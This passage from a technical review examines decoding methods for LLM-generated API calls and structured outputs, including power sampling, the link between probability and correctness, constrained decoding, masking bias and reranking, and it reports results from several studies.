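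Ye and colleagues scored one answer per request, so their figures do not measure how well probability would order ten candidates for the same request. In the example with requests A to D, AUROC for the first calls is 1. They also could not test the strongest commercial models, which usually do not disclose token probabilities. Predicting correctness may be harder still in tasks with many steps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

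### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

The case for trusting probability within a prompt comes mainly from mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, has greatly improved reasoning. Several studies suggest that it mostly makes models concentrate on answers that were already probable before this training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same effect from an untrained "base" model by sampling from a sharpened version of its distribution, the power distribution:

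$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, this is the model's own distribution. When $\alpha$ is 2, an output that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the mode remains, which beam search also tries to find.

A low temperature has a similar effect but sharpens each next-token distribution separately. In Karan and Du's example, one first token leads to a single output with probability 0.40, and another leads to two outputs with probability 0.25 each. (These sum to only 0.90, but the comparison still holds.) With $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution gives the first token a weight of $0.40^2 = 0.16$ and the second $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$. Low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities before squaring, so the first token's weight is still 0.16 but the second's is $(0.25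 + 0.25)^2 = 0.25$, which makes the second token more likely.

Karan and Du think that preferring tokens that lead to a few probable endings helps with reasoning, because a token that leads only to improbable endings is often a mistake. In an API call, however, the same preference can favor the closing bracket over the comma before a needed argument.

As with global normalization, the denominator covers too many outputs to compute. Karan and Du's sampler avoids it by comparing only two outputs at a time. It writes a block of text, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after that position. If $y$ is the old version, $y'$ the new one and $q$ the probability of proposing one from the other, the sampler accepts the new version with probability

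$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y' \mid x)^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y \mid x)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

The method moves on to the next block after a fixed number of attempts. With three small open models, it came close to reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and sometimes beat it on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a sampler for the same distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

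Sharpening relies on an assumption that *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, states openly: among continuations of a fixed prompt, the more probable ones tend to be correct more often. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, express the dependence as a formula. For any property $f$ of an output,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(f(y),\, \log p(y \mid x)\big)$$

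If $f$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the left side is the change in accuracy as $\alpha$ increases. Accuracy rises only while correct outputs have a higher average log probability than wrong ones. Both averages are over the already sharpened distribution, so accuracy can rise with a little sharpening and then fall with more.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) retested Karan and Du's sampler in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, keeping the original $\alpha = 4$. They used MATH500 and the harder problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

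| Test | Base model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.80 | 71.10 | 73.45 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B | 74.60 | 75.98 | 78.53 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.80 | 46.15 | 49.65 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.67 | 10.00 | 9.58 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 |

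Power sampling beat ordinary sampling by 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH500 but did not consistently improve results on AIME. On AIME, it raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without any final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Reinforcement learning did much better than either method, scoring 84.37% on MATH500 with the 4-billion-parameter model.

Power sampling's gain on MATH500 came mostly from problems the model could already solve. In eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 408 of the 500 problems at least once with ordinary sampling and 400 with power sampling. It solved ten problems only with ordinary sampling and two only with power sampling.

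### Four levels of correlation

Zenn and Geiping measured how far the assumption behind sharpening holds. They tested 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 0.6 to about 8 billion parameters. Half were base models, and half had further training. The six benchmarks, with up to 500 prompts each, were MATH500, HumanEval, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (exam questions), MedQA (medical exam questions) and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, such as those about format.

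They used eight decoding methods. Four adjust the distribution at each step: low-temperature sampling and three methods that remove improbable tokens (top-k, top-p and ε-sampling). Two search for the most probable output: beam search and best-of-N, which draws up to 32 samples and keeps the most probable. The last two, including Power-SMC, sample from the power distribution.

| Outputs compared | Held fixed | Link between probability and correctness |
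|---|---|---|
| From different decoding methods | Model and benchmark | Inconsistent |
| From different settings of one method | Model, benchmark and method | Inconsistent |
| For different prompts | Model, benchmark, method and setting | Mostly positive |
| For the same prompt | All of these and the prompt | Zero on average, except on MATH500 |

When Zenn and Geiping changed a method's setting, its outputs nearly always became more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across benchmarks, even when they chose each method's best setting after seeing the results. Power sampling regularly found more probable answers, but these were sometimes less accurate.

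Across different prompts, the strength of the correlation between log probability and accuracy depended on the benchmark and the kind of model, and hardly at all on the decoding method. It was strongest on MATH500. Zenn and Geiping measured it by sorting the outputs by log probability into ten equal groups and comparing each group's average log probability with its accuracy. Because averaging hides individual exceptions, log probability can mispredict the correctness of many single answers even when the correlation between groups is nearly perfect. A rank correlation computed on individual outputs showed the same pattern with less extreme values.

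On IFEval, probability and correctness were negatively correlated for base models, often strongly, so their more probable outputs broke the instructions more often. Zenn and Geiping suggest that these models may have seen few examples of instruction-following, or may be unable to tell likely text that obeys the instructions from likely text that ignores them. After further training, the correlation became slightly positive. The schema for a structured output is also a set of instructions about form, so a base model might assign higher probability to calls that ignore it.

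The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt from each model at a low temperature, then computed the rank correlation between probability and correctness for each prompt. The correlations varied widely on both sides of zero. Correct answers tended to be more probable than wrong ones for some prompts, but less probable for about as many others. Only MATH500 had a positive average correlation, which fits the gains from power sampling there.

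The correlation between probability and correctness tended to be higher for prompts where more of the 32 answers were correct, although the results for individual prompts varied a lot. Across whole benchmarks, the strength of this relationship also rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for the others. Probability is therefore least reliable on difficult prompts, where a good way to choose an answer is most needed. Zenn and Geiping also took the most common answer among several samples, and found that weighting each vote by its probability often gave worse results than counting all votes equally.

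These results may understate how well probability predicts correctness for API calls, since none of the six benchmarks involves calling a tool. Many of the answers, which could be up to 3,072 tokens long, contained step-by-step reasoning, so much of their probability depended on how the model phrased that reasoning. In a function call, a few uncertain tokens account for most of the difference in probability between candidates, and those tokens often determine whether the call is correct.

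Zenn and Geiping's beams also differed from a typical candidate list. Their widths were only 1 to 3, and vLLM's length normalization favored long outputs. Beam search often returned answers that were less accurate and less probable in total than low-temperature samples. These results therefore provide little evidence about a list of ten calls ranked by total log probability.

The restaurant experiment gives indirect evidence for such a list. When Alpaca's ten candidates included the correct call, it came first 56% of the time. If each list contained one correct string, a random order would have put it first 10% of the time. When the T5-Large text-to-SQL model's candidates included a correct query, one came first 91% of the time, though lists with several correct queries make that figure easier to reach. Beam lists also contain some very improbable candidates, which are easy to rank below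 the correct one. Still, probability clearly did much to place correct candidates first in both experiments.

### The likelihood trap

In open-ended text, quality can fall as probability rises near the top of the probability range. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue short text passages and asked crowdworkers to rate the results. The ratings improved with log probability up to about −58 and then got worse. The researchers call this the likelihood trap.

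For a passage about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation had a log probability of −74, while a far more probable one, at −14, mostly repeated the passage. Very improbable continuations were nonsense. Every continuation had exactly 30 tokens, so length cannot explain this pattern.

The researchers did not examine what causes the trap, though they mention that others have blamed model biases or flawed training data. Random sampling rarely runs into the trap, since fewer than 0.5% of samples fell beyond the turning point.

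They also tried an early form of power sampling that discarded everything beyond that point, but it still did worse than ordinary token-by-token methods. One reason may be that the turning point differs between prompts, so a single cutoff removed nearly half of the samples for some prompts and almost none for others. In another test, raters preferred text sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to random samples with the same total log probability, so the total evidently did not reflect everything that affected quality.

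The figure of −58 does not apply directly to API calls. A 26-token call whose tokens each have a probability of 0.97, the average that Ye and colleagues found, has a log probability of −0.79. Calls are also less likely than continuations of passages to fill up with repetition. The curve combined continuations of many passages, so it does not show how probability ranked different continuations of the same passage.

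### Why a wider beam can still help

Searching for more probable outputs has improved the accuracy of structured outputs. In *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained on Code* (Shin and Van Durme, 2021), OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, turned requests into small programs. The prompt contained 20 examples, and a grammar blocked invalid output. On 100 questions about a calendar from the Overnight dataset, accuracy was 0.75 with a beam width of 1 and 0.86 with a width of 5. On 200 requests from SMCalFlow, a harder set of conversations about calendars, weather and places, accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.345.

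The wider beam also helped without the grammar, raising accuracy from 0.73 to 0.80 on the calendar questions and from 0.280 to 0.315 on SMCalFlow. When Codex wrote a restricted form of English that software then translated into a program, the calendar score rose only from 0.84 to 0.86, a difference of two questions. On SMCalFlow, this version gained as much as the programs did, rising from 0.305 to 0.355. The samples are small and the model is old, but newer models also wrote better grammar-constrained SQL with beams up to a width of 4.

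Both results can hold because moving toward more probable outputs does two things. It removes rare mistakes, each of which has little probability, and it increases the weight of any wrong output that is more probable than the correct one. Suppose a model gives one wrong call a probability of 0.20, four spellings of the correct call 0.15 each, and 20 other wrong calls 0.01 each (illustrative numbers). Sharpening changes the share of correct samples as follows:

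| $\alpha$ | Correct call | Most probable wrong call | Other wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| 4 | 56% | 44% | less than 0.1% |
| 8 | 29% | 71% | less than 0.1% |
| No limit (mode only) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At first, accuracy rises because the 20 rare mistakes almost disappear. After that, sharpening only moves probability from the correct spellings to the one wrong string that is more probable than each of them. If one spelling of the correct call had been the most probable string, accuracy would have kept rising to 100%.

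Widening a beam can have the same two effects. A moderately wider beam corrects search errors, as Codex's results suggest. Once few search errors remain, widening the beam further helps little and may add wrong calls that outrank the correct one.

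## What blocking invalid tokens repairs and what it leaves

In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output as the model generates each token, and masks the rest by setting their probability to zero. A forbidden value such as "Burgers" therefore never enters the beam. FANTASE, the system that Wang and colleagues built after their restaurant experiment, does this for API calls.

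### Following a call as the model writes it

Before decoding starts, FANTASE uses simple text patterns to build a lookup table from the API documentation. The table lists the packages (groups of functions), the functions in each package, the required and optional arguments of each function, and the permitted values of each argument. If a service changes, the developer can rebuild the table without retraining the model.

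During decoding, the program checks for punctuation marks because they show which part of the call comes next. Wang and colleagues call these marks structural tokens.

| The model has just written | The program looks up | The model may write next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All packages | A package name |
| `.` | The functions in that package | A function name |
| `(` | The arguments of that function | An argument name |
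| `=` | The permitted values of that argument | A permitted value, or any text if the documentation has no list |
| `,` | The same arguments as before | An argument name |
| `)` | The required arguments | Nothing more, if every required argument is present |

If a required argument is missing when the model writes the closing bracket, the program replaces the bracket with a comma, and the model has to continue.

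Names usually consist of several tokens. `Restaurants_1` has five, so the model would normally run five times to write it. FANTASE stores the permitted names in a trie, a tree in which each branch is one token, and runs the model only where the tree forks. Where only one token can follow, the program adds it directly. With this shortcut, constrained beam search took 6.3 seconds per call on DSTC8, compared with 15.1 seconds for ordinary beam search.

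### The five restaurant calls under these rules

Blocking invalid tokens prevents the model from generating three of the five candidates from the restaurant search as written, but the model can still turn each of them into a different output.

| Original rank | Where the program intervenes | What the call can become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the closing bracket, because `cuisine` is missing | The correct call, if the model adds "American" and closes |
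| 2 | At "Burgers" | Candidate 3, if the model writes "American" and closes after the city |
| 3 | Nowhere | The same call |
| 4 | At the closing bracket, because `cuisine` and `city` are missing | The correct call, if the model adds both with the right values |
| 5 | Nowhere | The same call, which is correct |

The substituted comma forces the model to generate another argument, but not necessarily the missing one. After the price range and the city, the model could generate `serves_alcohol`, which the user never mentioned, and the program would then replace the next closing bracket with a comma as well.

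Candidate 3 lacks only the price range. It passes every check because, after the city, the schema allows both the bracket that ends candidate 3 and the comma that leads to candidate 5. If the program leaves all other probabilities unchanged, candidate 3 still ranks above candidate 5.

The repaired version of candidate 1 might overtake both, depending on how the software scores the forced comma. Suppose, for illustration, that candidate 1 has a probability of 0.11 just before its closing bracket, and that the model gives the bracket 0.90 and the comma 0.08. Suppose also that the missing cuisine and the final bracket have a combined probability of 0.684 after the comma, and that candidate 3 has a total probability of 0.06. If the forced comma counts as certain, the repaired call scores 0.11 × 0.684 = 0.075 and ranks first. If the comma keeps its probability of 0.08, the repaired call scores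 0.006 and falls far behind. Wang and colleagues do not say which score the comma gets. Tokens that the program adds from the trie without running the model have no probability, so they presumably count as certain.

### Why one dataset gained far more than the other

Wang and colleagues tested the constraints on DSTC8 and on API Bank, another set of conversations that end in API calls. They used a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca and two 7-billion-parameter versions, one trained on each dataset. The table shows the percentage of calls that matched the reference, without and with constraints. Beam search had a width of 4.

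| Model and search | DSTC8 | API Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 13B, greedy | 37.63 → 42.33 | 24.06 → 56.64 |
| Alpaca 13B, beam search | 40.49 → 44.17 | 24.31 → 62.66 |
| Trained 7B, greedy | 46.63 → 59.30 | 48.62 → 65.66 |
| Trained 7B, beam search | 47.44 → 62.78 | 50.53 → 67.17 |

The figure of 62.66 is uncertain because another table in the paper lists 58.65 for the same test, and the gain of 34.34 points given in the text is consistent with 58.65. With either figure, API Bank gained about ten times as much as DSTC8.

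The prompts probably account for most of this difference. Each DSTC8 prompt gave Alpaca two worked examples of a call, while the API Bank prompts contained none, so on API Bank the constraints supplied a format that the model had not seen. The API Bank calls were also simpler, averaging 2.3 arguments compared with 3.4 for DSTC8, and had about half as many turns of conversation to interpret.

Wang and colleagues also removed the documentation from the prompt but kept the constraints. Accuracy with beam search fell only from 44.17% to 42.54% on DSTC8, but on API Bank it fell from 58.65% to 23.05%. The constraints still blocked every undocumented name on API Bank, so the model mostly failed to choose the right call among the valid ones.

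In the earlier error analysis, 42% of the wrong first-ranked calls looked fixable by enforcing the documentation, but the gain in the main test on DSTC8 was much smaller. With ordinary beam search, 59.5% of Alpaca's calls were wrong, and the constraints reduced this by 3.7 points, or about 6% of the failures. The samples and beam widths differed, which may explain part of the gap, but a repaired call can also still be wrong, as when candidate 2 turns into candidate 3. The constraints removed 29% of the failures for the model trained on DSTC8, perhaps because that model understood more of the conversations, so a formal mistake was more often the only thing wrong with its call.

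Wang and colleagues expected constraints to help larger models less, because larger models make fewer of the mistakes that constraints prevent. The frontier models Yu and colleagues examined fit this expectation, since their failed calls almost never broke the schema.

### Valid calls that are still wrong

Sometimes a constraint takes effect only after the real mistake. In a 2023 study of GPT-NeoX by Wang and colleagues, a user asked for a "10 Day forecast". The model wrote `DATE_TIME="today"` and added a nonexistent argument, `FORECAST_DAYS`, with the value 10. The correct call had a single argument, `DATE_TIME="10 Day"`. Blocking `FORECAST_DAYS` cannot change the "today" in front of it. The model can still close the bracket there, and the service will return the weather for one day. The study's own form of constrained decoding eliminated all violations of the documentation.

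Small models show the same division between errors of form and errors of meaning. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that the outputs of several small models fit the schema 78.6% to 92.9% of the time without constraints and 100% of the time with them. Constraints can correct a missing field or a number written as text, but they can't restore a whole call that the model left out, because the shorter output is still valid.

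Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, measured how much is left to correct in calls to real web services. Their main test has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. An endpoint is a web address plus a method, such as reading or writing data. They tested 24 open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, with greedy decoding. In one version of the task, the model wrote the whole call in JavaScript. In the other, it received the correct endpoint and wrote only the arguments.

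A program translated each service's official specification into patterns that the output had to match. The table shows averages over the models.

| Task | Measure | No constraints | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole call | Correct | 13% | 28% |
| Whole call | Endpoint does not exist | 31% | 0% |
| Whole call | Code runs | 92% | 81% |
| Arguments only | Correct | 26% | 57% |
| Arguments only | Contains an argument not in the specification | 39% | 0% |
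| Arguments only | Code runs | 98% | 85% |

The constraints removed every invented endpoint and argument, yet on average 72% of whole calls and 43% of argument lists were still wrong. The averages omit models that produced no working code. Several models produced working code only with constraints, so the whole-call averages with and without constraints cover slightly different sets of models. But every model improved on these tasks. The best open model, Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, went from 30% to 50% of whole calls correct.

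The patterns could not check for some of the remaining errors. They enforced the type of a value, such as text or a number, but not its permitted range. For example, Google Calendar's documentation limits a results page to 250 entries, but it states this only in a written description, so the program did not enforce the limit. No pattern can check whether an existing endpoint is the one the user needs.

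Maninger and colleagues attribute the drop in working code partly to constraints that force a model away from the code it would usually write. Their patterns allowed only the most common way to write a request, and some models may usually write it another way. On a second set of 28 tasks taken from public code, constraints raised average accuracy but lowered whole-call accuracy for 6 of 23 models.

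Also adding documentation to the prompt raised average accuracy on whole calls by a further 43% in relative terms, but lowered it by 14% when the models wrote only the arguments. The documentation led them to include optional arguments that the task did not need. One was Asana's `opt_pretty`, which formats the response for human readers and appears in the description of every Asana endpoint. Constraints do not block an argument like this, because it is valid at every endpoint.

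### Required arguments that the user never supplied

Like FANTASE, Maninger and colleagues' program does not let a model finish before it has written every required argument. This helps if the model left out something the user said, but if the user never said it, the model has to make it up. If a user of the invented weather service asks only "Will it rain tomorrow?", the program will reject `forecast(day="tomorrow")` because it lacks a city, and keep inserting commas until the model names one. The user then gets a forecast for the wrong place, whereas without constraints the call would have failed and the user would have noticed.

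FANTASE's accuracy figures cannot measure this drawback, because every test conversation had a correct call. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested for it more directly by asking 13 models questions whose answers were not in the input. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies. When GPT-5.5 could answer in free text, it said in 98% of cases that there were no replies to judge. When it had to fill a required JSON field for the sentiment of the replies, it invented a sentiment in all 40 attempts. With required fields, ten of the 13 models invented an answer every time.

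Models may invent content even when the grammar lets them give no answer. Usman also ran five open models with constrained decoding, using a grammar that always allowed a special "no answer" value. On the three fields that led to invented content, the models never used this value in 203 trials. They used it 12 times on a fourth field, where it made no difference to the answer. Larger models did not reliably avoid inventing content either. Within one family, the smallest and largest models declined to answer, while the middle one invented something.

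Models also differ in how well they recognize that a required argument is missing. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) tested six models, all of which followed the required response format in almost every case. On the 34 cases with a missing argument, their scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.91.

### How masking changes the probabilities

After masking, the remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software usually scales them back up. This changes the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. The valid outputs 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/3. With masking,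 the first digit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 1, only 100 is possible, so 100 gets 1/2, while 001 and 010 get 1/4 each.

In general, let $\alpha(y_{<t})$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens after the prefix $y_{<t}$. The probability of a valid output after masking and rescaling is then

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\prod_t \alpha(y_{<t})}$$

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that the divisor depends on the prefix. An output gains the most probability where the model gave forbidden tokens high probability and the program forced it to write something else.

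The effect can put a valid but wrong value into an API call. Suppose a user of the restaurant service asks for fried chicken, and the right value is "American". The model's most likely output is "Chicken", which the schema forbids, but the first token of "Chicken", "Chi", also starts the allowed value "Chinese". As an illustration, say the model gives "Chi" a probability of 0.60, "American" 0.30 and forbidden first tokens 0.10. After "Chi", it gives the ending of "Chicken" 0.95 and the ending of "Chinese" 0.02.

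| Value | Model's own probability | Share of the two valid values | After masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012 | 3.8% | 66.7% |
| American | 0.30 | 96.2% | 33.3% |

When the model writes "Chi", the mask permits the token because at least one valid value begins with it. At the next step, only the ending of "Chinese" is allowed, so rescaling raises its probability from 0.02 to 1. Greedy decoding returns "Chinese" because "Chi" is the most probable first token. A beam of width 2 keeps both "Chinese" and "American", and ranks "American" first if it uses the model's own probabilities or "Chinese" first if it uses the rescaled ones.

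Rescaling can also help the correct call by accident. In the earlier example of an omitted argument, the full call (0.359) ranked below the short one (0.40). If a fifth of the probability after the comma belonged to argument names outside the schema, masking those names would raise the right name's probability from 0.7 to 0.875. The full call would then score 0.449 and rank first.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, observed the distortion in Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, about 90% of its answers ended in 1. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With the grammar, only 30% of the answers ended in 1. The model chose 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to write 00000.

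To avoid this, the program would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it continued from there without masking. For "Chi" that chance is 0.02. Plain masking treats every chance above zero as 1. The exact chance is usually impossible to compute because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with plain masking and lowers its estimates after each sample, using the probability of the tokens it blocked. With enough samples, it reaches the right distribution.

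Dang and colleagues estimate the chance in advance with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model that they train to imitate the language model. They combine it with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several outputs in parallel, gives each a weight that corrects for the masking, and regularly replaces low-weight outputs with copies of higher-weight ones. On 1,000 function-calling requests in JSON format, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 66.4% of the time with plain masking, 69.7% with 16 parallel outputs, and 71.6% when the hidden Markov model guided those outputs. With the largest hidden Markov model, decoding was about ten times slower than unconstrained decoding.

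Every output of the guided method satisfied the schema, so the other 28.4% were valid calls with the wrong content. Correcting the distortion only restores the model's own relative probabilities for valid calls. If the model gives candidate 3 a higher probability than candidate 5, candidate 3 will still rank higher after the correction.

Plain masking can still produce invalid results. For example, a model can keep opening JSON brackets, each of them permitted, until it reaches its length limit. In Dang and colleagues' tests with 16 parallel outputs, 4.6% of JSON results were invalid for reasons like this. Their method also blocks tokens that would leave too little room to finish the output.

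Another approach trains the model to work within the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward that combines the probability of the output given the input with the probability of the input given the output. Each probability alone favors a different kind of degenerate output. This training improved constrained greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes. On two of the tasks, greedy decoding after training matched or beat beam search without the extra computation of a wider search.

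### A grammar that rejects correct SQL

Constraints can also block correct outputs if the rules are incomplete. This happened in Chermsirivatana and MacCormick's text-to-SQL study of Qwen2.5 models, which compared beam search with voting on the results of sampled queries. The table shows execution accuracy, and its last three columns list beam search first and voting second, with the same number of beams or samples.

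| Parameters | No grammar, greedy | Grammar, greedy | 2 beams or samples | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.135 | 0.139 | 0.203 / 0.159 | 0.238 / 0.201 | 0.245 / 0.248 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.326 | 0.351 | 0.482 / 0.348 | 0.502 / 0.403 | 0.505 / 0.450 |
| 3 billion | 0.477 | 0.445 | 0.516 / 0.469 | 0.549 / 0.489 | 0.562 / 0.513 |
| 7 billion | 0.643 | 0.600 | 0.648 / 0.615 | 0.662 / 0.628 | 0.654 / 0.640 |

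With greedy decoding, the grammar improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score but lowered the scores of the two largest models by 3 to 4 points. For the largest, it corrected 28 queries and made 73 correct ones wrong. Rescaling cannot be the direct cause, because it multiplies the probabilities of all permitted tokens at a step by the same factor. Their order does not change, so greedy decoding returns the same query as before if that query fits the grammar.

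The spoiled queries were valid SQL, but the grammar did not cover them. It had no rule for the condition `IS NOT NULL`, for outer joins, which keep rows without a match in the other table, or for some short names for tables. After the word `IN`, it allowed another query but not a plain list of values. When a model started to write one of these, the mask forced it to continue the query differently. Larger models write more correct SQL on their own, so the grammar could fix fewer of their queries and spoil more.

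Chermsirivatana and MacCormick asked whether a wider beam could replace a larger model. With eight beams, the 0.5-billion-parameter model closed half the gap to the next size up, and the 3-billion-parameter model closed about three quarters. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter model caught up fully, scoring 0.482 with two beams against the larger model's 0.445. But the grammar had lowered the larger model's score. Without it, the larger model scored 0.477 with greedy decoding, almost the same as the smaller model with two beams.

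Beam search outperformed voting, the opposite of what earlier research found on unconstrained reasoning tasks. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick suggest two explanations but tested neither. The grammar may make the samples too similar for voting to help, or a weak model may repeatedly produce the same wrong result. The comparison used only one sampling run per setting, at one temperature, and voting had generally done better in preliminary tests on smaller sets of questions.

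Chermsirivatana and MacCormick also ranked beams with a length penalty of −2.0, rather than by plain sequence probability, to favor finished queries over longer ones. If their software applies the penalty as the Hugging Face library does, it multiplies each query's log probability by the square of the query's length, which strongly favors short queries. That may suit SQL under a grammar that always lets a query continue, but for API calls it would make beam search even more likely to omit optional arguments.

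The study did not test a wide beam without the grammar, so it cannot show how much of the gain depends on combining the two. A wider beam may partly make up for the damage the grammar does, because the search can drop a query that the mask has forced off course and continue with another. For the largest model, the best constrained beam scored 0.662, only about two points more than greedy decoding without the grammar.

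## Choosing from the list by another score

Reranking reorders a candidate list by a score other than the model's own sequence probability. It adds no candidates, so if a second score replaces a wrong top call with the correct one, the search had already found the correct call and only the ranking was wrong. A failed attempt is less informative, because the second score may be no better than the first. With Alpaca's API calls, reranking could have corrected the top choice in up to 32% of conversations, since the correct call was in the list for 73% but ranked first for only 41%.

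### Predicting the request from the output

In an early test from semantic parsing, *Reranking for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Yin and Neubig, 2019) used TranX, the parser that Huang and colleagues later trained with global normalization. On Django, a dataset of Python lines paired with English descriptions, TranX's first candidate was correct for 77.3% of the descriptions, while its beam of 15 candidates contained the correct line for 84.0%. In about two in five of its failures, the output matched the general intent of the description but omitted part of it or got part of it wrong, for instance by leaving out an argument.

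Yin and Neubig kept the parser's log probability and added three other scores. With $x$ for the request and $z$ for a candidate, the total is

$$R(z, x) = \alpha_0 \log p(z \mid x) + \alpha_1 \log p_{\text{rec}}(x \mid z) + \alpha_2 \log p_{\text{match}}(x, z) + \alpha_3 |z|$$

The second term reverses the task. A separate model takes the candidate as input and computes the probability of the user's request. If the candidate leaves out something the user asked for, that part of the request becomes hard to predict. The model scores the same request for every candidate, so a short candidate gets no advantage from having fewer tokens.

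The third term estimates whether the request and the candidate mean the same thing. Its model matches words in the request with pieces of the code, compares each match and combines the results. It learned from requests paired with correct code and with wrong candidates from the parser's own lists. The last term is a fixed reward per token, like Murray and Chiang's. Yin and Neubig tuned the four weights on separate examples.

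One request in ATIS, a set of questions about flights, was for nonstop round-trip flights between two cities. The parser made the same kind of mistake that Alpaca made with the price range. The table shows the scores on a log scale.

| Candidate | Parser | Reconstruction | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstop flights between the cities | −2.0 | −11.1 | −14.3 |
| Nonstop round-trip flights between the cities | −2.3 | −4.2 | above −0.01 |

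The parser scored the incomplete query slightly higher, but the request was about 1,000 times more probable given the complete one. Even if the reconstruction score had only 5% of the parser score's weight, and no other scores were used, the complete query would rank first.

The parser can also score a wrong candidate far above the correct one. For a description of code that raises an exception if a version's length is not 5, TranX gave the single word `raise` a log probability of −0.1, or a probability of about 90%. The correct line, which included the condition, had a log probability of −3.3. The reconstruction score was −61.7 for `raise` and −17.0 for the correct line, and the reranker chose the correct line.

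| Dataset | Beam width | First candidate | After reranking | Best in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEO (geography questions) | 5 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 90.9 |
| ATIS | 5 | 87.6 | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| Django | 15 | 77.3 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| CoNaLa (overlap with reference code) | 15 | 24.35 | 30.11 | 37.08 |

The first three rows show exact-match percentages averaged over five runs. On Django, reranking recovered 2.9 of the 6.7 points available. The gain on GEO was smaller than the variation between runs. On CoNaLa, exact matches rose only from 2.5% to 2.8%, so the reranker mostly found code that was closer to the reference but still different from it.

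Reconstruction contributed most on Django. Without it, accuracy fell to 78.1%, compared with 79.9% without matching and 80.0% without the token reward. Reconstruction also favors candidates that include more of the request, so length may still have mattered even though removing the token reward had little effect.

In the restaurant search, a reconstruction score would probably rank candidate 5 above candidate 3, because "moderate price range" is easier to predict from a call that contains it. But "burger joint" is also easier to predict from "Burgers" than from "American", so the score could rank a call with the forbidden value "Burgers" higher, unless constrained decoding had already removed it.

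### FANTASE's small scorer

FANTASE reranks API calls with RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model about a hundredth the size of the Alpaca model that generates the calls. To train it, Wang and colleagues ran beam search with Alpaca on the training conversations and scored each candidate by how well it matched the reference call. RoBERTa learned to predict this score from the conversation, the API documentation and the candidate.

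The training objective combines the squared error of each prediction with a term that rewards the correct order among candidates for the same conversation. Squared error alone can favor predictions that rank the candidates wrongly. Suppose the correct call has a target score of 1 and a call without the price range has 0.67 (illustrative numbers). Predictions of 0.80 and 0.82 put the wrong call first, yet they have smaller errors than predictions of 0.70 and 0.30, which give the correct order.

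The candidates are then ranked by the scorer's prediction instead of by sequence probability. The table shows the percentage of correct calls with a beam width of 4.

| Method | DSTC8 | API Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 40.49 | 24.31 |
| Beam search and scorer | 46.42 | 33.33 |
| Constrained beam search | 44.17 | 62.66 |
| Constrained beam search and scorer | 48.88 | 64.41 |

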